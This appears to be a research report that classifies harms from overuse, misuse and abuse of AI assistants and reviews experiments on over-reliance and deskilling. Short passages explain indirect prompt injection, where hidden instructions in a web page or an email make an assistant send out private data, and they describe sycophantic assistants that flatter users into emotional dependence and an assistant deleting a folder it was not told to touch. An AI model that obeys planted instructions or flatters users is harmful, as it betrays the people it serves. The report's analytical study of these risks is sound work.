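# Harms from overuse, misuse and abuse of generative AI assistants by individuals, businesses and governments

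## What overuse, misuse and abuse mean, and who the users are

A generative AI assistant is a computer system that answers requests in ordinary language and may also use software tools, for instance to search the web, edit files or send email. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text until it can write a plausible reply to almost any request. These replies may be wrong, and wrong ones usually read as fluently as right ones. People use assistants to draft letters, write software, make sense of a diagnosis or simply to talk. Some of this use causes harm, because people rely on an assistant too heavily, trust it with work it cannot do, or use it against other people.

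*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which an assistant is an artificial agent that converses in natural language and whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. In the paper's example of a restaurant booking, the assistant asks what food the user likes, looks in the user's calendar, searches for places, checks the options with the user and fills in the restaurant's web form. This definition excludes chatbots that only answer questions. Answers alone can still do a lot of damage, so the looser definition is better for studying harm.

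Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant by its intended job, not by what it manages to do. Under this definition, an assistant that sends an email its user did not want sent is still an assistant, but it has malfunctioned. If an assistant had to meet its user's expectations to count as one, this system would not qualify. The definition is useful because it makes it possible to separate failures of the machine from failures of the person using it.

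OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes the company's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT grew from one billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. OpenAI also says it reaches more than two million businesses, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026), a Chinese news item about an OpenAI post. OpenAI reported in the same post that six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for almost twice as many kinds of work.

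Microsoft estimates AI use independently of OpenAI's own count. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share of the world's working-age population using AI at 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that Microsoft's figure rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, with 73.3% using AI in the United Arab Emirates but only 13.4% in Thailand. The global share of 18.8% is roughly a billion people aged 15 to 64. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that the figures are approximate because Microsoft scales up anonymised usage data from its own platforms to each country's population, with thin coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. They also cover generative AI products in general, not only assistants. Even a rare harm can affect many people at this scale, since one in 10,000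 of OpenAI's weekly users is 120,000 people.

### Harm, risk and incident

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as any outcome that is bad for people or their interests, and risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. For example, if an assistant tends to give wrong doses for a common medicine, there is a risk whenever someone asks about that medicine. Harm occurs when someone falls ill from a wrong dose, and the event counts as an incident only if someone records it.

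Incident databases miss many harms, especially gradual ones. A student who slowly loses the ability to write an essay is harmed, but the loss has no date and nobody reports it. Li and colleagues point out that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harms that accumulate without one triggering event are unlikely to appear there.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) limits "harm" to damage that the use of a system does to "third-parties".

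Read strictly, that definition excludes the student, who has hurt nobody else. Much of the harm from overuse is to the users themselves, so the broader definition from Li and colleagues fits the subject better.

### Three kinds of use

Overuse is relying on an assistant so much that harm builds up, even if each single use is harmless. It usually begins with cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to reduce the mental effort a task takes. Offloading is mostly beneficial when people use a calculator, for example, but constant offloading can lead to deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill through lack of practice. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that AI developers have neglected deskilling and addiction, and trace both to excessive dependence on assistants and excessive trust in them. Overuse therefore includes emotional dependence. A person who talks to an assistant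 for hours every evening and lets friendships lapse may be harmed even if the assistant never gives a bad answer.

Misuse here means using an assistant, without intending harm, for a task it is unfit for or without the checks the task needs. Other writers define the word differently. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), for example, applies it only to deliberate acts, not accidents. Whether an assistant is fit for a task depends on the assistant and the stakes. A tax return needs checking even if the assistant is usually right about tax, but a birthday poem doesn't. As the technology improves, a task that no assistant was fit for in 2024 may suit one in 2026.

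Abuse is knowingly using an assistant to harm, deceive, exploit or unlawfully control other people. A fraudster who has an assistant write messages in the voice of a victim's daughter is abusing it, even if the messages turn out badly.

Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, or handing over a task that should stay with a person. It can fall under more than one category. Doing it once, even on a first day with ChatGPT, is misuse rather than overuse, and a person can overuse an assistant for years without accepting a false statement.

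To sort a case, take one harm at a time and work through these questions in order:

1. Did the user knowingly set out to harm, deceive, exploit or unlawfully control others? If so, it is abuse.
2. If not, was the assistant unfit for the task, or did the user leave out checks that the task needed? If so, it is misuse.
3. If not, does the harm come from how much or how often the user relies on the assistant? If so, it is overuse.

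The question about intent comes first because abusers are often careless too, and a scam full of invented details still counts as abuse. The question about fitness and checks comes before the one about quantity because a single bad use can be enough to explain a harm. If the answer to every question is no, the harm falls outside the scheme.

Malfunctions, in which an assistant acts against its user's wishes, are also outside the scope of this report. An example is an assistant that is told to tidy one folder and deletes another. A false answer is also a failure of the machine, but it is within scope because it does harm through a person who accepts it, and accepting an answer is a way of using the assistant. The deleted folder does harm without anyone accepting anything. A malfunction can still follow from misuse. A firm that gives an untested assistant the power to delete customer records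 is misusing it, whatever the assistant does next, because the assistant is unfit for that task.

### Three kinds of user

An individual is a person acting on their own behalf. A business is a company or other private organisation, and a government is any public body, from an army to a town council. What employees do as part of their job counts as use by their employer, even if they use a personal account the employer never approved. A police officer who uses an assistant to track a former partner is acting on their own behalf, so that is abuse by an individual. By the same reasoning, members of a fraud ring count as individuals, and a state's hacking unit counts as part of a government.

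A company can be both a provider, which develops an assistant and offers it to others, and a deployer, which uses an assistant in its own work or builds it into its service. A company counts as a user when it is a deployer, even if it also built the assistant. For example, OpenAI is a provider when it offers ChatGPT to the public, and it is also a business user if it answers customer complaints with ChatGPT.

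Customer service also shows why the user can be hard to identify. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish assistants that serve one person, assistants shared by a family or a small firm's staff, and assistants open to anyone who meets some condition, such as needing help with an order. With the last kind, the customer types the question, but the company chose the assistant for the job. If the assistant quotes a refund deadline that nobody at the company checked, the harm comes from misuse by a business. A customer who had no other way to ask is a third party, meaning a person or group harmed by an assistant they did not choose to use. The target of a scam message is also a third party, and may never learn that an assistant wrote it.

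Sorting a harm by its user does not settle who is to blame. Chalkidis and Søgaard link addiction to loneliness and distress, but also to the systems' flattery, humanlike manner and constant availability. Providers have a good deal of control over those features. A lonely person's dependence on a companion app is overuse by an individual. If the company behind the app knew that the dependence was hurting people and designed for it to keep them paying, the case also involves abuse by a business.

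Crossing the kinds of use with the kinds of user gives nine categories:

| | Individual | Business | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overuse** | A student has an assistant draft every essay and can no longer write one alone | A software firm's junior programmers never learn to find faults themselves | A ministry's analysts lose the ability to work through a budget unaided |
| **Misuse** | A patient changes a dose on the strength of an unchecked answer | A shop's assistant quotes refund terms that nobody compared with the real policy | A council publishes a machine-translated flood warning that no speaker of the language has read |
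| **Abuse** | A fraudster poses as a victim's relative | A hotel chain posts thousands of invented guest reviews | A security service unlawfully sifts private messages for critics to arrest |

No established taxonomy appears to combine these kinds of use with these kinds of user, so the grid is a working synthesis. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of AI speech generators, takes a similar approach, classifying harms by the affected party's exposure to the system and the responsible party's intent. The grid uses the type of user instead of exposure because different rules and remedies apply to a teenager, a bank and a police force. It does not show how common or severe the harms in each category are.

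### One case under changing facts

In a hypothetical case, a benefits clerk must decide whether a man with a back injury qualifies for disability support. The clerk asks an AI assistant to summarize the man's 140-page file, and the summary leaves out a surgeon's report. The clerk pastes the summary into the decision without opening the file, and refuses the claim.

The clerk was doing the office's work, so the user is a government, and the claimant is a third party. The assistant did what the clerk asked, though badly, so it did not override its user. The clerk wanted to clear a backlog and did not mean to hurt anyone, but left out a check the task needed. A summary may be a reasonable aid, but a decision about someone's income requires a person to compare the summary with the file. The case is therefore misuse by a government and needs no further sorting.

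Suppose the whole office works this way for two years. The wrongful refusals are still misuse, but there are more of them, and the managers who allowed the practice bear more of the responsibility. A separate harm has also grown, and it would remain even if the office began checking every summary properly and the summaries had become accurate. The clerks have not read a whole file in two years, and the newest never have. When the service goes down, or a claim arrives that is unlike any before it, they decide slowly and badly. Nobody intended this harm, and it comes from the amount of reliance, since each use passed its check, so it is overuse by a government. It can also lead back to misuse, because clerks who can no longer read files well will be poor at checking summaries against them.

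A different motive also changes the classification. If a manager under pressure to cut spending tells staff to have the assistant write summaries that omit evidence in the claimant's favour, this is abuse by a government, however often it happens.

The case is harder to classify if the manager gives no such order but learns that the summaries keep leaving out medical evidence, notices that the refusals save money, and does nothing. Even with that knowledge, leaving the system alone out of inertia is still misuse, though a serious case of it. Keeping the system because it denies people money the law entitles them to is abuse. The claimants receive the same letters either way, so distinguishing the two would probably require internal emails or a witness.

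## How published taxonomies classify harm from use

Researchers classified the harm people do with machines long before AI assistants existed, and security specialists and lawmakers have since developed their own schemes. Some terms, especially "misuse" and "abuse", appear in several schemes with conflicting meanings. A count of "AI misuse" may cover only deliberate crimes in one publication and only careless reliance in another, so readers have to reconcile the definitions before comparing the counts.

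### What "misuse" and "abuse" mean elsewhere

One influential set of terms comes from research on automation at work. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines misuse as over-reliance, in which an operator trusts an automated system so much that they stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting a system that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how the change will affect the performance of the people who work with the machine.

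The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* illustrates misuse in this sense. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and then ran aground. The error could hardly have lasted that long if the crew had been checking the system. Parasuraman and Riley found that how well operators monitor a machine depends partly on their workload, the machine's reliability and how clearly it displays its own state. Assistants display their state poorly, because an invented court case looks just like a real one on the screen.

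Most of what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse is also misuse in the nine-category grid, since the operator leaves out a check. Some of it is overuse, as when a pilot who always flies on autopilot loses the skill of landing by hand. Their term "abuse" is more confusing because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. Suppose a public hospital replaces its night interpreters with an assistant and never asks the nurses how they would notice a bad translation. Parasuraman and Riley would call that abuse, but in the grid it is misuse by a government.

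They also argued that this kind of abuse makes the operator's role a by-product of the automation and can lead operators to misuse or disuse it. In the benefits office, for example, the clerk's remaining job is to notice what a summary left out.

Security researchers use the words differently. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, written almost five years before ChatGPT appeared, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) describe attacks they expected AI to make cheaper or newly possible. They define malicious use "loosely", as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This definition requires intent, but they also mention algorithmic bias as an "unintentional" form of misuse that other researchers had already studied. They leave out indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise without malice, such as a race between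 developers who cut corners on safety.

Brundage and colleagues cover both the use of AI against people and attacks that compromise an AI system to hurt someone. Gabriel and colleagues call these "malicious use" and "malicious abuse", terms they credit to Brundage and colleagues. Malicious use is the intentional use of AI for harmful ends, whether or not it is a crime, and malicious abuse is the exploitation of an AI system itself. In indirect prompt injection, an example of malicious abuse, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an assistant is likely to read. If the assistant follows them, it may send its user's private data to the attacker. Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter also separate abuse from use in an article for *IEEE Access*, but they classify harms differently, listing algorithmic trading and "unintended AI outcomes" under malicious abuse.

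An attack belongs in the grid only if the attacker uses an assistant against people. Hijacking a stranger's assistant to steal from its owner meets this test and counts as abuse. Corrupting a model's training data merely to make the model useless falls outside the grid, because the attacker has damaged an assistant without using one.

Gabriel and colleagues also describe a harm that involves no attack in the usual sense. People who let an assistant guide their decisions also defer to whoever controls it, and a malicious controller, which may well be a company or a state, could nudge them a little at a time. This might be legal and might not even break the terms of service, but it is still abuse in the grid if the controller knowingly exploits people.

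The EU AI Act defines misuse by reference to what the provider has written about its product. Under *Article 3*, a system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, according to the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is any use, whatever the user's motive, that departs from this purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

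The intended purpose of a general assistant is harder to identify than that of a machine that reads X-rays, because the provider may offer the assistant for almost anything. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its Copilot assistant, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. This would depart from the intended purpose however careful the screening was. In the grid, it would be misuse only if Copilot were unfit for the task or the company skipped the necessary checks.

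A person can also misuse an assistant while using it for its intended purpose. For example, if a provider advertises an assistant for legal research and gives no instructions about checking its answers, a lawyer who relies on them without checking is misusing it within that purpose.

### Schemes that sort by layer, cause or type of risk

Some schemes cover harm from AI in general, so harm from use is only part of their subject. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, ask where a harm arises. They borrow from safety engineers, who learned that testing each part of a complex system separately misses the accidents that come from parts interacting. Their framework has three layers:

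- **Capability** covers the AI system alone, for example how often it gets facts wrong.
- **Human interaction** covers what happens when people use the system. Whether a falsehood misleads anyone depends on who is reading it, for what purpose, and how the product presents it.
- **Systemic impact** covers effects on society, the economy and the environment, such as a general loss of trust in the news.

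Tests that measure only capability will usually miss overuse. Weidinger and colleagues mention a hypothesis that isolation from overusing technology may appear only after frequent exposure, and between sessions rather than during them. They also point out that an effect too small to detect in individual users may become clear across a society. They reviewed the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities, while few covered human interaction or systemic impact.

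Causes are the basis of a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,612 risks from 65 existing taxonomies, whereas *Generative AI Misuse* and the taxonomy by Li and colleagues start from reported cases. They coded each risk by entity, intent and timing:

| Code | Options | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
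| Entity | A decision or action by a human / by an AI system / other | 39% / 41% / 20% |
| Intent | An expected outcome of pursuing a goal / an unexpected one / other | 34% / 35% / 31% |
| Timing | Before deployment / after deployment / other | 13% / 62% / 25% |

"Other" is common because the coders followed each original taxonomy's wording and did not fill in what it left open. Nearly all harms from use occur after deployment, so timing does little to distinguish among them. Intent is more useful, but an outcome counts as intentional if it is expected from pursuing a goal, which is a looser standard than the grid's for abuse. If the benefits manager knowingly keeps a faulty system to clear a backlog, the wrongful refusals are expected, so a coder could reasonably mark them as intentional, even though they are misuse in the grid.

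Slattery and colleagues also sort risks by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. "Malicious actors and misuse" accounts for 16% of the risks and "human-computer interaction", which includes over-reliance, for 7%. These percentages are shares of entries in taxonomies, so they reflect what writers have worried about, not how often harm occurs. One subdomain, "overreliance and unsafe use", merges overuse with misuse because it includes both emotional dependence on an assistant and reliance on one in a medical emergency.

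The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, which the experts also call "misuse", means deliberately using AI to cause harm. Malfunctions are failures and unexpected harmful behaviour of the AI system. Systemic risks come from deploying AI widely across society.

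This division has no separate category for over-reliance. The experts discuss it mainly under systemic risks to human autonomy, along with weaker critical thinking and emotional dependence. But they also mention dependence in their chapter on malicious use, as an unintended effect of products that developers have optimised for engagement. The case of a patient who accepts an assistant's wrong advice about a dose is particularly hard to classify, because the false answer is a malfunction but the patient's uncritical trust falls under systemic risks. Yet this harm does not depend on many people using assistants.

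The table below translates the main terms into those of the grid.

| Scheme | Its term | Nearest term in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and Riley | Misuse | Misuse, sometimes overuse |
| Parasuraman and Riley | Disuse | None |
| Parasuraman and Riley | Abuse | Usually misuse by a business or government |
| Brundage and colleagues | Malicious use | Abuse that threatens someone's security |
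| Gabriel and colleagues | Malicious use | Abuse |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Malicious abuse | Abuse, if the attacker uses the assistant against people |
| EU AI Act | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Misuse or abuse that departs from the provider's stated purpose |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Malicious use | Abuse |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Human autonomy and integrity harms | Often overuse |
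| Slattery and colleagues | Malicious actors and misuse | Abuse |
| Slattery and colleagues | Overreliance and unsafe use | Overuse and misuse |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Abuse |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunctions | Misuse, if a person wrongly accepts the output; otherwise none |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Systemic risks to human autonomy | Overuse and some misuse |

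Most of the taxonomies have a term fairly close to "abuse", but none has a term that means only overuse. Finding evidence on overuse therefore means searching under dependence, autonomy and over-reliance, then excluding cases where a single unchecked answer caused the harm.

### One set of invented citations under every scheme

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline asked the court to dismiss a passenger's injury claim, and the passenger's lawyer replied with a filing that cited several earlier decisions. According to *Incident 541* in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT had invented cases that the lawyer presented in court. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the passenger's lawyers did not realise the citations were fabricated.

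The lawyers were doing their job and meant no harm, but someone has to look up the cases cited in a legal filing. In the grid, this is misuse by a business. The airline, whose own lawyers had to deal with decisions that did not exist, is a third party. The client is also a third party if the lawyers chose ChatGPT without asking him.

The classification would change if the lawyers had known the cases were fake and filed them to deceive the judge. The next table compares the real case with this hypothetical one.

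| Scheme | The lawyers believed the cases were real | The lawyers knew they were fake |
|---|---|---|
| The grid | Misuse by a business | Abuse by a business |
| Parasuraman and Riley | Misuse | No suitable category |
| Brundage and colleagues | Not malicious use | Malicious use only if the filing threatens someone's security |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Not malicious use | Malicious use |
| EU AI Act | Foreseeable misuse, if outside the intended purpose | Same as for the real case |
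| Weidinger and colleagues | Misinformation, from capability and human interaction | Malicious use, from capability and human interaction |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human or AI; unintentional; after deployment | Human; intentional; after deployment |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction | Malicious use |

Parasuraman and Riley's terms describe operators who rely on a machine too much or too little, so they don't fit the dishonest lawyers, who rely on ChatGPT as much as their plan requires. The lawyers' dishonesty doesn't change how their use is classified under the EU AI Act's definition, which depends on the provider's stated purpose and what people can be expected to do.

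The framework of Weidinger and colleagues accounts most fully for the case of the honest lawyers. ChatGPT's tendency to invent cases falls under capability, and the lawyers' belief in them falls under human interaction. If such filings became so common that judges had to verify every citation they read, there would also be a systemic impact. Slattery and colleagues' codes require a choice between the AI system and a human as the cause, but the facts do not settle which to choose, since an AI system made up the cases and a human filed them.

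The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists invented precedents in legal briefs as an example of hallucination, which is a type of malfunction. The OECD's *US Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2025) instead describes lawyers' use of such citations in California and New Jersey as "misuse". That document is an entry in an incident monitor that relies partly on AI-generated text. A count of malfunctions and a count of misuse could therefore both include these filings, and adding the two totals would count each filing twice.

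### Which schemes record the kind of user

None of these schemes categorises users as individuals, businesses or governments. Parasuraman and Riley distinguish operators, designers and managers, all of whom could work for a company or a government. Brundage and colleagues mention both individuals and organisations as attackers. Gabriel and colleagues discuss authoritarian governments that might use assistants to monitor and target citizens, but do not sort malicious uses by type of user. Slattery and colleagues distinguish humans from AI systems, but do not divide human users into types.

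The EU AI Act comes closest. Its definition of a deployer, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, covers people, companies and public authorities that use an AI system under their own authority. But the definition doesn't distinguish between these groups, and it excludes personal, non-professional use. A student who has ChatGPT write every essay is not a deployer. Much of the harm in the individual column of the grid therefore involves no deployer.

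Databases of real events often name the people involved, so readers can work out the kind of user. For *Mata v. Avianca*, the AI Incident Database lists OpenAI as the alleged developer and two lawyers as deployers. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court cases, enters "Lawyer" in its column for the party that used AI. That entry alone doesn't settle the kind of user, because a lawyer may work for a firm or for a public prosecutor.

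Intent is easier to find in such records, but results vary widely. One coding scheme in the AI Incident Database covers 100 incidents and classifies 72 as accidents, four as deliberate or expected and 24 as unclear. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies MIT's causal codes to incidents, classifies 51% as intentional. Much of this gap is probably because the two sets cover different events. Google, Amazon and Tesla are most often responsible in the smaller set, while the most common purpose of the systems in MIT's set is making deepfake videos. Neither percentage measures how much of all harm from AI is intended.

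### Overlap, faulty design and tools left unused

One objection to all these schemes is that their categories overlap. Weidinger and colleagues call the boundaries between their layers gradual, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that its categories are not mutually exclusive. The grid reduces overlap by having people answer its questions in a fixed order. The order is a convention, but two people who follow it and agree on the facts should reach the same answer.

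This method works less well when two users contribute to the same harm. Suppose a firm lets its assistant read incoming email and open customer records without testing whether this is safe. An attacker emails hidden instructions, and the assistant sends the records out. The attacker has committed abuse and the firm has committed misuse, but the customers suffer a single harm. Both categories are correct, so it is best to answer the questions separately for each user and record both categories. The category counts may then add up to more than the number of harms, and anyone publishing totals should say so.

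Another objection is that naming the user as the cause hides faulty design. Safety engineers often prefer "use error" to "user error", because "user error" implies the person is at fault. If many competent people make the same mistake with a product, the product is probably part of the cause. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* should have looked up their cases, but they were using a tool that presents real and invented cases in the same confident style.

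Conversely, calling the event a malfunction hides the fact that the lawyers could have caught the error by looking up the citations.

The objection is partly right, although naming the user does not settle who is to blame. The grid includes managers who introduce a bad system, because their organisation is a user, but it leaves out a provider that carelessly designs a confusing assistant, even if the design leads thousands of other people into misuse. The simplest remedy is to record the provider next to the category, as the AI Incident Database does. Researchers could then check whether the same mistake is common with one assistant but rare with another that similar people use for similar work, which would make the design the more likely cause.

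A list of harms from use also omits the harm of not using a helpful tool, which automation researchers have studied for decades. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) report that earlier research found operators often under-use automated aids as well as relying on them too much. Lee and See describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

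Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which designers produce when they ignore how rare the problem is. For example, a program that checks legal citations might flag 95% of invented ones and wrongly flag 5% of real ones. If one citation in 100 is invented, then out of 10,000 citations the program will flag 95 of the 100 invented ones and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so only 16% of its warnings will be correct. If assistants improve until one citation in 1,000 is invented, only about 2% of the warnings will be correct, although the checker's error rates have not changed. Lawyers will be tempted to switch it off, and if they then file unchecked citations, disuse of the checker will have led to misuse of the assistant.

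The grid covers that harm, but it cannot cover harm to people who use no assistant. Suppose 1,000 patients without access to a doctor ask an assistant about a dose, and 20 of them come to harm because its answer is wrong. If 100 would have come to harm by guessing, the assistant has prevented a net 80 injuries, yet a list of harms from use would contain only the 20. If the patients could easily have asked a pharmacist who makes almost no mistakes, using the assistant added nearly all of the 20 injuries. Sorting harms cannot distinguish these situations, because doing so requires comparing people who have an assistant with similar people who do not.

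## Experiments on relying too much on an assistant

The most reliable way to compare people with and without an assistant is a randomised trial. Researchers choose at random who gets the assistant, so the groups should differ only by chance at the start, and a large enough gap at the end is probably due to the assistant. In trials of over-reliance, they usually then take the assistant away and test everyone unaided.

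### How reliance leads to harm

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence. It often develops when someone checks an assistant's first few answers, finds them correct and starts checking less. People short of time or attention also tend to accept an answer without verifying it, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

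More accurate assistants can strengthen people's bias toward relying on them too much. If each check takes ten minutes and one answer in 20 is wrong, a careful user spends an average of 200 minutes checking for each error found. If one answer in 100 is wrong, that rises to 1,000 minutes. Users are then more tempted to skip the check, although the remaining errors may be just as harmful.

Researchers can measure reliance by asking people for an answer before and after they see advice. The "weight of advice" is how far people move towards the advice, as a share of how far they could have moved:

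weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A person who guesses 40, sees the assistant suggest 80 and settles on 70 has given the advice a weight of 0.75, because they moved three quarters of the way towards it. This is over-reliance only if 80 was a bad suggestion, so experimenters have to mix good advice with bad and see whether people can tell them apart. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the few such studies of language models mostly use true-or-false questions, which are much simpler than what people usually ask an assistant.

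Cognitive offloading can do harm even if every answer is correct, because people who ask an assistant for an answer miss the practice of solving the problem themselves. This can deskill experts and keep beginners from ever acquiring a skill. Most experiments test beginners, because people can learn something new in an hour but lose an established skill much more slowly.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that offloading can also reinforce itself. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that unaided work takes too long, so they offload more. They also miss the chance to find out what they can do alone.

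Emotional dependence has a different cause: sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of truth or good advice. For example, a man could describe a quarrel with his brother and be told by the assistant that he was right to be angry. He feels better, so he comes back after the next quarrel and talks to his brother less. Eventually he has few people left who might tell him he was wrong. Developers can unintentionally strengthen this cycle when they train assistants on people's ratings, because people often rate agreeable answers highly.

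### Learning with an assistant, then working alone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised on set problems and then took an exam on similar problems without help. Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes had just their books and notes, some had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT, and some had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same GPT-4 model but had instructions to give hints and withhold answers. Teachers also supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solutions and common student mistakes.

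The table below shows the results as marks out of 100. Each AI group's figure is the average mark for students with books and notes plus the effect Bastani and colleagues estimated for that group's program.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 marks, or 48%, but lowered exam scores by 5.4 marks, or 17%. Students who used it did not think they had learned less than the others. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its effect on exam scores was too small to distinguish from zero.

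The exam loss is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about one mark to about ten. Dividing the loss by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' scores vary, gives an effect size (*d*) of about 0.2. Researchers use effect sizes to compare results from tests with different scales. An effect of this size is conventionally considered small, though these students had spent only four sessions with the program.

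GPT Base answered practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues found little sign that students did worse on the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it. Most of its errors were logical, and students did not do significantly worse on an exam problem when GPT Base was prone to logical errors on the matching practice problem. The researchers conclude that students mainly used the program as a "crutch", asking for solutions without working through them.

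Liu and colleagues put that explanation to a harder test by giving people an assistant that was almost never wrong. They supplied GPT-5 with the solution to every problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 10 to 15 minutes they removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. They recruited 1,222 American adults for three trials and analysed data from 1,058.

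| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from GPT-5, so more weak participants stayed in that group. In the second trial, the researchers screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the effect fell by more than half, to about the size of the exam loss in Turkey.

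People who had used AI also gave up more often. In the reading trial they skipped 8% of the final problems, compared with 1% for the others. In the better fractions trial the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants were paid the same whether or not they answered correctly, and some may have lost interest when the convenient tool was taken away, so their scores may reflect motivation as much as ability. Students in a real exam have more reason to keep trying, but the Turkish students still did worse in an exam that counted towards their grades.

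A much better-known experiment provides weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays using a language model, a search engine or no tools, with 18 in each group. Participants wrote three essays over several months while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The language-model group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In a fourth session, 18 people switched conditions, and those who stopped using the language model still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands.

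Kosmyna and colleagues call the possible long-term harm "cognitive debt". Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that the design needed about 159 participants. They found that the paper contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session, and argue that lower connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or shifting attention. People also remember less of a text they did not write, which would explain the quoting result. That result is a good reason to doubt that the students learned much from the essays, but it does not show that they had become worse at writing.

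### Skills at work

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning a new tool, as many do on the job. The tool was Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the programmers had used before. They had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with it. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution, and everyone could search the web. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

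The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. That is a gap of about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%. The effect size was 0.74, much larger than in the mathematics trials. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing faults in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest this is because the unaided programmers had more faults to fix. The typical unaided programmer ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with the assistant ran into one. Everyone with the assistant finished the second task, but four of the 26 unaided programmers did not, so the unaided group looked less productive even though it learned more.

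Debugging skills are especially important because programmers now often supervise AI-written code. A junior programmer who relies on an assistant for debugging gets less practice at finding the assistant's mistakes. As with the benefits clerks, overuse can then lead to misuse.

*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a larger trial at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants, but only 487 completed both of their assigned tasks, so the usual description of almost 1,000 participants overstates the trial's size. The consultants attempted data science problems outside their normal work. One group had ChatGPT and was trained to use it, while the other was trained to use Google and programming websites.

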